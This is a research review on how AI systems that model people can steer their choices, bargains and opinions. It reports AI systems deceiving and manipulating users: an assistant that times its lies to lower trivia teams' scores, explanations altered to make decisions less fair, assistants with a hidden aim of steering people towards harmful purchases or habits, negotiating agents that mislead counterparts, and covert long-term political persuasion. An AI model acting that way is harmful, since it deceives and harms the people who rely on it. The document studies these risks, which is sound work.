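The adversary with the right model achieved a bias of 26.4 percentage points above an even split against the imitation of people, while the one with the wrong model achieved only 8.1. Both had the same control over the rewards, so most of the steering depended on a suitable model of the person. This is stronger evidence for the value of modelling than the 70% result, which combines the effects of modelling and control. But the researchers did not test the adversary with the wrong model on real people.

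Real people were also harder to steer than the learned model. They may have differed from the people whose choices it was trained on. The adversary may also create situations that rarely arise in ordinary play, so the model has little data on them and predicts less well.

### Steering with a rule of thumb

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice influence people more effectively than psychological principles do. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or an algorithm that responded to each person's choices. The organisers tested the entries on more than 3,000 online participants, who each made 100 choices.

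Two reports from 2025 differ on which method steered people's choices best. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their hand-designed algorithm beat every other entry, with people choosing the target 69.8% of the time. The university is probably describing the contest between fixed schedules, the subject of the organisers' 2023 preprint, whereas Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm responded to each person.

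The algorithm was based on the idea that people like patterns. At first, every second click on the target square earned a reward, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, before the gaps shortened again. Trying the other square paused the pattern until the person returned to the target. The algorithm put rewards on the other square at the same moments as target rewards, or saved them for the end.

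People who faced this algorithm won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% on the target, won 28, while the rest won 24.6. Players who committed less to one option were more likely to find the rewards that the algorithm had left until the end.

This algorithm did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, although nobody has compared the two directly. In a task this simple, an algorithm that starts from a good guess about people in general and responds to what a person has just done may work as well as a network trained on hundreds of people.

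People differ widely in how easily they can be steered, which the averages don't show. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, fitted very small networks to people's choices and classed 36% of people as resistant to steering. These people had shown almost no preference between the options beforehand. A measure of each person's earlier behaviour correlated with susceptibility at −0.60, so someone with records of that behaviour could pick out easier targets in advance. George and colleagues propose using the same kind of measurement to detect whether a company's reward system is steering its users.

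### Timing and trust

In Dezfouli and colleagues' second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and do nothing for the rare kind. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. It could not see how anyone responded, so it relied on a model of people in general. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

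The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, because people made more mistakes on them as the task went on. It still spread them out, since people would have needed to stay alert only briefly for a tight cluster. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly careful participants.

The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and invested some amount x with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary returned a share s of the tripled amount. The round's earnings were therefore

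person: 20 − x + 3xs
adversary: 3x(1 − s).

One adversary learned to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to gain people's trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random, but random repayment is easy to beat, and any selfish player would keep everything in the last round without a model. The model was more useful in the earlier rounds, where the adversary had to judge how much repayment would keep people investing.

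Another adversary learned to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible. When someone invested 10 units, it returned about 30%, close to the one-third that would leave both sides with 20. If someone invested less than 5, the adversary would earn less than the person even if it kept everything. It therefore made large early repayments to encourage bigger investments. The final gap in earnings was smaller than with the random trustee or the selfish adversary, so the same method can steer people towards a fair result.

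### Misleading explanations and advice

A machine that doesn't control people's rewards may still control the reasons it gives for its advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) gave people an AI's recommendation and scores for how much each fact had supposedly contributed to it. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a piece of text was biased or toxic.

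For each task, Li and Yin trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people, who each judged 15 cases. The network predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Li and Yin then searched for the explanation most likely, by the network's predictions, to produce a decision they had chosen. They kept the recommendation the same and required the scores in the new explanation to add up in its favour. The method did not require access to the AI that made the recommendations.

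In one test, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair. In the income task, they chose explanations meant to lead people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. They compared the groups on two kinds of mistake, which in this task were wrongly calling someone a high earner and wrongly calling someone a low earner. In three of the four tasks, the manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap between groups on one of these measures. The evidence was weaker for toxic text.

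People rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the originals. This suggests they noticed nothing wrong, though the ratings are weaker evidence than asking them directly about tampering would be. When Li and Yin instead chose explanations to lead people to the decision most likely to be correct, accuracy improved in every task except the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

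An adviser can also do harm by choosing when to give a wrong answer. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues had 25 teams of three students answer 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers, each student divided a fixed number of influence points among the three teammates and the AI. The team earned the points given to whoever was right. The assistant was 75% accurate for the first ten rounds. After that, it timed its lies to lower the team's score. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student with the best record so far, if that student was wrong.

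To plan its lies, the assistant had to predict how much influence it would have. For 12 teams it used a model from psychology, in which average trust in a teammate with n successes and m failures is

(1 + an) / (2 + an + bm),

where a and b set how much each success and failure counts. The full model then scaled each student's trust in the others so that it added up to 1. For the other 13 teams, the assistant used a neural network that considered the last five rounds. The network predicted the students' allocations better, and its attack significantly reduced scores. The psychological model's attack had no statistically clear effect, and the difference between the attacks was itself significant.

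The attack with the better model did more damage, but the attacks also had different objectives and planning horizons. The assistant also knew the correct answers, an advantage that did not come from modelling the students. No team had an assistant that gave the same number of wrong answers at random, so some of the harm may have come from bad advice alone. Similarly, Li and Yin did not test misleading explanations designed without the model.

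### When people learn what the machine is doing

None of these experiments warned people that a machine was trying to steer them and then measured whether they adapted. The closest evidence comes from the trivia teams, who saw the correct answer after every round. They relied less on the AI's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but only after it had done much of the damage. Feedback on many real decisions is slower or less certain, which would make a bad adviser harder to notice but would also make the attack harder to plan, since the assistant needed an accurate record of who had been right.

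People may respond to a warning before they see any mistakes. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) studied 1,395 people in an online auction, some of whom faced AI agents trained on human play. As its title indicates, what people hear about an artificial opponent affects how they compete. But an auction opponent doesn't control the rewards for every choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would protect people in the two-square task.

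In the two-square task, the adversary determined the result of every click, and participants had no other source of information. Such control is rare outside the laboratory. A shop or an app controls only part of what its customers experience, and they can look at competitors or ask a friend. Dezfouli and colleagues also paid online volunteers only 40 cents plus a cent for each reward, so they had little reason to look for a hidden pattern. On the other hand, each session was short, whereas a company may have years of records and many chances to try again.

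## Does knowing the other side win a better bargain?

A company that can predict what a customer will accept can use the prediction to set a price. The value of that knowledge is easiest to calculate when the seller names a price once and the buyer can only accept or refuse. Suppose the seller has no costs, and the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who doesn't know this value and asks for p will make a sale with probability 1 − p, and so expects to earn

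p(1 − p).

The seller's expected payoff is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. The buyer accepts half the time and saves 0.25 on average when she does, so her expected gain is 0.125.

A seller who knows the buyer's value can ask for exactly that amount. Average earnings double to 0.5, and the buyer gains nothing. But every buyer now gets the good, including those with values below 0.5 who would have refused the single price. Half of the seller's extra 0.25 comes from charging more to people who were already buying, and half from the new sales.

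### Partial knowledge

A seller who knows a little about the buyer may leave both sides better off. Suppose the seller learns only whether the buyer's value is above or below 0.5. The best price for the upper half is still 0.5, and everyone in it accepts. The best price for the lower half is 0.25, which half of those buyers accept. Nobody pays more than before, and some buyers who previously couldn't buy now can. But if the seller learns which quarter the value falls in, buyers as a group do worse than if the seller knew nothing.

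| What the seller knows | Seller's average earnings | Buyer's average gain | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.125 | 50% |
| Which half the value is in | 0.313 | 0.156 | 75% |
| Which quarter the value is in | 0.391 | 0.102 | 87.5% |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0 | 100% |

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every way the gains from trade can be divided when a seller sorts buyers into groups and charges each group its own price. Any division is possible if it meets three conditions: buyers don't lose, the seller earns at least as much as from a single price, and the two sides together gain no more than the goods are worth. In the example above, buyers could get anything from 0 to 0.25, and the upper figure is twice what they get from a seller who can't tell them apart.

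An example with six buyers shows how they can reach that upper limit. Two of them value the good at $1, two at $2 and two at $3. The best single price is $2, which earns the seller $8 and saves the two $3 buyers $1 each. Now suppose the seller can tell only which of two groups a buyer belongs to. Group A contains both $1 buyers, one $2 buyer and one $3 buyer, and group B contains the other two. In group A, prices of $1 and $2 both bring in $4, so the seller is willing to charge $1. It charges group B $2 and still earns $8 in total, but the buyers now save $4 instead of $2.

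The seller wouldn't choose this grouping, because it would earn more with more detailed knowledge. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company with data on many consumers might release the data grouped this way, perhaps under pressure from regulators. Even then, one of the $2 buyers pays $1 and the other pays $2, so buyers would still have a reason to misreport their values. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to a technical claim in Bergemann and colleagues' paper about replacing random prices with fixed ones, but the proof of the main result used random prices.

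### Stronger and weaker agents

When both sides can haggle, the seller can no longer simply name a price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents haggled over real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend. In an interview of under ten minutes, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

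Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees exchanged their goods based on the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. The price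 estimates include only completed sales, so they may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trading partners.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one of them, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Ratings of unfairness to opposite sides could cancel out in an average near 4, but satisfaction ratings showed no clear difference either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. By then they had seen the results of all four markets, so they had more to compare than an ordinary customer would.

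The experiment varied the agents' general capability, not their knowledge of the other side. Opus may have predicted its trading partners better, or it may simply have asked for more. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. Anthropic didn't report how well either model predicted the other side's choices.

Earlier simulations also found that weaker agents cost their users money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with sales in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent earned 7% to 14% less. The models are now old, and these comparisons also varied general capability. But some buyers lost money because their agents gave information away.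 When a seller asked about their budget, many buyer agents revealed it, despite instructions to avoid this unless necessary. Sellers then raised their offers towards the budget, even above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

Capability may do more to increase the total gains than to win a larger share of them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three companies' best models achieved 98.9% of the maximum joint profit and their weakest achieved 91.0%. All the factors studied together explained only 7% of the variation in joint profit and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Capability accounted for 66% of the explained variation in joint profit, but only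 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. By far the largest influence on the buyer's share was how patient the prompt told each agent to be.

When two models from the same company bargained, the stronger one took more. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. This agrees with Anthropic's result, which also compared two models from one company. But capability predicted the outcome poorly when the two sides used models from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' flagships.

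### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent gains in a negotiation from knowing the other side's priorities. Two copies of the same model, Qwen3-235B, negotiated the sale of a car under a contract with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities and advice to use it as leverage. The table gives each side's average result, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal.

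| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

When only the seller had a list of the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The agents had understood the information, and in their written reasoning they identified those priorities early and mostly correctly. Even agents without a list inferred them from the conversation more accurately than chance. But informed sellers used the list to please the buyer, giving up terms without getting much in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

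Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would concede and demand. This made individual offers look more strategic but did not clearly improve the deals. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same weakness when it played the seller. Both models date from 2025, and their failure fits the distinction Riemer and colleagues drew between predicting a partner and adapting to one.

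Some newer models also failed to profit from knowing something more valuable, the other side's reservation price (the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept). In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents haggled over groceries for up to six rounds. Both sides named a price simultaneously in each round, and they traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's.

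In all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the uninformed side got more of the gains, taking 58% to 70% as the buyer and 62% to 68% as the seller. By contrast, economic theory generally predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gains.

The opening offers help explain this. Suppose a buyer knows only that the seller's limit for a bag of rice is between $1.20 and $2.10. It may open near $1.20, whereas a buyer who knows the limit is $1.80 has little reason to bid below that. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. They conceded more afterwards but still finished ahead, so their ignorance worked rather like committing to a tough position. Informed agents often misled the other side about their own limits, but they made less demanding opening offers and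 gave away too much.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) attributes concessions of this kind to training that rewards politeness and cooperation. That may be part of the reason, but a general habit of conceding wouldn't explain why buyers do better with some companies' models and sellers with others. Liang and Xu found that when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

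Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer. When neither side knew the other's limit, training increased the buyer's share of the gains by 10 to 14 percentage points. When only the buyer knew both limits, the increase was 34 to 37 points. The larger increase suggests that the model learned to exploit its knowledge as well as to bargain harder. A language model that judged the conversations also rated the buyer less honest after training, though the training did not directly reward deception.

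### Who can use the knowledge

Knowledge is worth more to an agent that can make a final offer. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a game where a buyer and a seller bargained over one good. Either both sides knew both reservation prices, or they knew only that a profitable deal was possible. The table shows the share of the gains that GPT-5.1 received as the seller when the game allowed only one offer and one reply.

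| Seller's role | Both know only that a deal is possible | Both know the exact reservation prices |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the offer | 68.8% | 97.3% |
| Can only accept or refuse | 27.4% | 0.4% |

Both sides had the same information, but only the one making the offer could use it to set the price. The result is close to the simple case in which a seller who knows the buyer's value takes everything. When the game allowed six messages and both sides knew the exact prices, the seller's share was 74.5% if it moved first and 32.6% if it moved second. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reached more even agreements in longer negotiations, while Grok 4.7 still took nearly everything when it was the seller and moved first. When only one side had exact information, it could still get less than its uninformed opponent if it moved second.

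Some of the recent models did exploit exact knowledge in a second game, in which two agents traded resources. Erdogan and colleagues designed some of the markets so that one agent had more room to gain at the other's expense. GPT-6 Sol's agents did well when they knew only which resource the other valued more. When they knew exactly how much the other valued each resource, the agent in the better position gained an extra 11.1% of the maximum joint gain, but the other lost 22.5%, so their combined gain fell.

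Knowledge can also prevent trades. In a one-shot auction with three buyers and three sellers, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others' values and costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. With exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so some pairs failed to trade even though both would have gained. In the simple case, by contrast, full knowledge leads to every possible trade because only the seller sets the price.

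### People at the bargaining table

Experiments in which people bargain against AI are less common, and so far they do not show AI gaining an advantage from better insight into the other side. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people exploited language models through persistence and adversarial prompts. It also cites a study which found that models tended to concede where a person would have held out.

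Other researchers have tested people and models separately on the same task. In Shah, Agarwal and colleagues' *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a seller who would accept as little as $225,000 for a house negotiated with a buyer who would pay up to $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000, exactly halfway. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller no gain, and the sellers often revealed their limit early despite instructions not to. These were small models and are now old. In the trading game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved similar total gains, and both did worse than programs using explicit Bayesian calculations.

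People who fear that the other side will use information against them may also hide facts that could help both. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain, for example, will hide her deadline so that the seller doesn't hold out for a higher price. Yang and Nyarko tested a way round this with 344 people, who negotiated such a sale in pairs. After some pairs had reached a deal, when revealing the deadline could no longer raise the price, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The proposals mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price, and people who had this help rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

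### Personalised prices

Shops usually name a price that customers can only accept or refuse, so knowing the most a customer will pay should be worth more to a shop than to a seller who haggles. Competition reduces this advantage, because a customer who can easily buy elsewhere will not pay much more than other shops charge.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published initial findings from an inquiry into what it calls surveillance pricing. Its staff examined documents from companies that supply pricing tools and advice to at least 250 businesses, including grocery and clothing shops. They found that such tools can use a person's location, browsing history, abandoned shopping baskets and mouse movements. Many of the published examples were hypothetical, so the inquiry documented what sellers can do but not how much more anyone paid.

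Some laws now require sellers to disclose personalised pricing. Since May 2022, European Union rules have required online traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires many sellers to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Neither notice has to include the price other people would pay or what the seller has inferred about the customer, so a shopper can't tell from it whether the seller's knowledge has raised or lowered her price. Bergemann and colleagues showed that either is possible.

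## Does knowing the listener make persuasion stronger?

A company that knows its customers can use the knowledge to choose its arguments as well as its prices. But an AI that changes people's minds may simply argue well, without having a good model of anyone in particular. To separate the two, researchers have to test the same persuader with and without information about the listener:

value of tailoring = opinion change with the information − opinion change without it.

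Comparing an informed AI with an uninformed person doesn't reveal this value, because the AI may be the better debater anyway.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared how persuasive GPT-4 and people were in debate, with and without personal information about their opponent. They recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly chosen side, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

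The researchers then estimated the odds that a participant would end up above any given level of agreement with the opponent's side, adjusting for the participant's initial agreement. The table compares those odds with the odds in debates between two people who had no personal data about each other.

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Person | baseline | −15.7% |
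| GPT-4 | +21.9% | +81.2% |

The widely quoted 81.2% rise in odds compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without it. If 40% of those who debated a person ended above some level of agreement, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.21, or about 55%.

The other well-known figure, 64.4%, expresses the same result as a probability, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It is the chance that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human debater, excluding cases where they were equally persuasive. It is not the share of debates GPT-4 won or of people whose minds it changed.

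Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 shows the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. The article originally called the difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. Only 150 people faced each version of GPT-4, too few to detect a moderate benefit reliably.

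Personal data did not clearly help the human debaters either, though they had only three or four minutes for each stage of the debate. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that any benefit came from which issues it raised.

On persuasive skill alone, earlier models were about equal to people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found an average difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Results differed a lot between studies, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only one of the twelve comparisons, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personalisation.

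### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured tailoring alongside other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Its three experiments included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

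The table gives the average persuasive effect before each change, and how much the change added. Both are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, developers' finished models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
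| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The first row is projected from the trend across models. Later training by developers could matter more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information made a chatbot 0.43 points more persuasive, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. They tried three methods. The simplest put the listener's initial opinion, and their stated reasons for it, into the chatbot's instructions. The other two used this information, along with details such as age and political party, to train the chatbot or to select its replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

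The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method also models the listener, but it relies on how people in general respond and on the conversation so far. For the open models, it increased persuasion about five times as much as personal information did on average.

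Even a chatbot given no personal information can learn about its listener from the listener's replies. The experiments therefore measure only the benefit of knowing more at the start, not the full benefit of modelling the listener. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people about 3 to 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the replies, and some from having time for more arguments.

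The number of factual claims does seem to matter. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

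Inaccuracy itself did not appear to make models more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that produce many claims may run out of good ones.

### Why tailoring may add little

Tailoring helps only if people differ in which argument moves them most, and if the persuader can tell who is who. Suppose half of all listeners move 10 points on hearing argument A and 8 on hearing argument B, while the other half do the reverse. Using either argument on everyone produces an average change of 9. A persuader who picks the better argument with probability q achieves

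10q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 2q.

A persuader who knows the listener perfectly gains only one point over a generic argument, and one who is right 60% of the time gains 0.2 points. Below 50%, tailoring works less well than the generic argument. In a long conversation, the persuader can also use both arguments, and so has less need to choose between them.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one of its two studies but not in the other.

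Suppose each of two arguments moved a different half of listeners by 10 points and the other half not at all. Perfect tailoring would then double the average effect of a generic message. The small gains from actual tailoring suggest either that people respond to much the same arguments or that the persuader can't tell who will respond to which. Demographic facts are a weak guide, since they barely improved Park and colleagues' predictions of survey answers. A listener's reasons for an opinion should be more useful, but the chatbots in the UK experiments sometimes had those reasons, and tailoring still added less than a point.

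Other political experiments also suggest that personalisation adds little. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one with more than 2,000 Americans, in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this experiment and the UK ones, notes that the American researchers detected no gain from personalisation. In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), neither personalised messages nor interactive chats did better than a single generic message.

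Advertisements show a similar pattern. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose between advertisements by AI and by human experts. When both were tailored to the viewer's personality, people chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. When both used general appeals, such as authority or scarcity, people chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. These were separate studies, and neither compared tailored advertisements with untailored ones, so they don't show how much difference tailoring made.

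Tailoring doesn't make a weak message strong, either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten political questions. All the models tailored their texts to the reader, but GPT-4's changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.3 standard deviations. GPT-4 is now very old, and the readers didn't talk with it.

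Even so, a gain of 0.43 points on 8.5 makes a message about 5% more effective, which could be worthwhile for a campaign that already has the data and can tailor messages at almost no cost.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an assistant could steer people towards choices that, unlike a change of political opinion, would directly harm them. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product the person didn't need or a habit of self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with an assistant.

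One assistant tried to help people, another secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same harmful aim and a set of established psychological tactics to use. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

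The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim caused great harm, and adding the tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches.

Sabour and colleagues varied the assistants' aims but not their knowledge of the user, so the trial doesn't measure whether modelling the listener makes persuasion stronger. The users' own model of the assistant may have mattered more. They had come for advice and had little reason to expect an adviser that would steer them towards bad choices. Between 76% and 87% of them described the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only a hidden aim, and 29% did when it also used tactics, so the tactics may have made the hidden aim easier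 to notice. People might also be more careful with real purchases than with hypothetical ones.

### Signals people don't choose to send

A persuader might gain more from knowing how someone is reacting during a conversation than from knowing their age or political party. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In two of each person's four conversations, the headset sent the chatbot changes in their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants did not know this until halfway through the session.

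During the secret half, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the signals. They moved at least one point in that direction in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

After people learned about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points. Either the disclosure or fatigue may have caused this, since the disclosure always came at the same point. The change in opinions did not clearly shrink, so learning about the sensing may have affected how people judged the chatbot more than how much it changed their opinions.

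These results suggest a larger role for modelling than the political experiments do, but the evidence is much weaker. The sample was small, and the chatbot received either both the signals and the instructions to adapt, or neither. When it had the signals, it also asked fewer questions and made its points more directly. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would show whether accurate signals mattered.

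### Getting to know someone over time

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the person. People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test. They felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, whichever version they used.

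Both personalised versions made people less willing to take advice on the first day. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Over time, the number of personal details people shared grew faster with the memory version than with the version without personalisation, although this finding was exploratory. A chatbot with a memory might therefore improve its model of a user partly by encouraging the user to say more. But none of these chatbots was trying to change anyone's mind about a particular issue.

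*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest trial, which used a general-purpose assistant running on newer models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The 3,160 participants used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers asked those who already used another AI to bring a summary of their preferences from it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant deliberately argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

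This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people whose assistants had not been doing this, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second.

The hidden persuader brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. Even among people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A typical mention contained about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People also rated the hidden persuader as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

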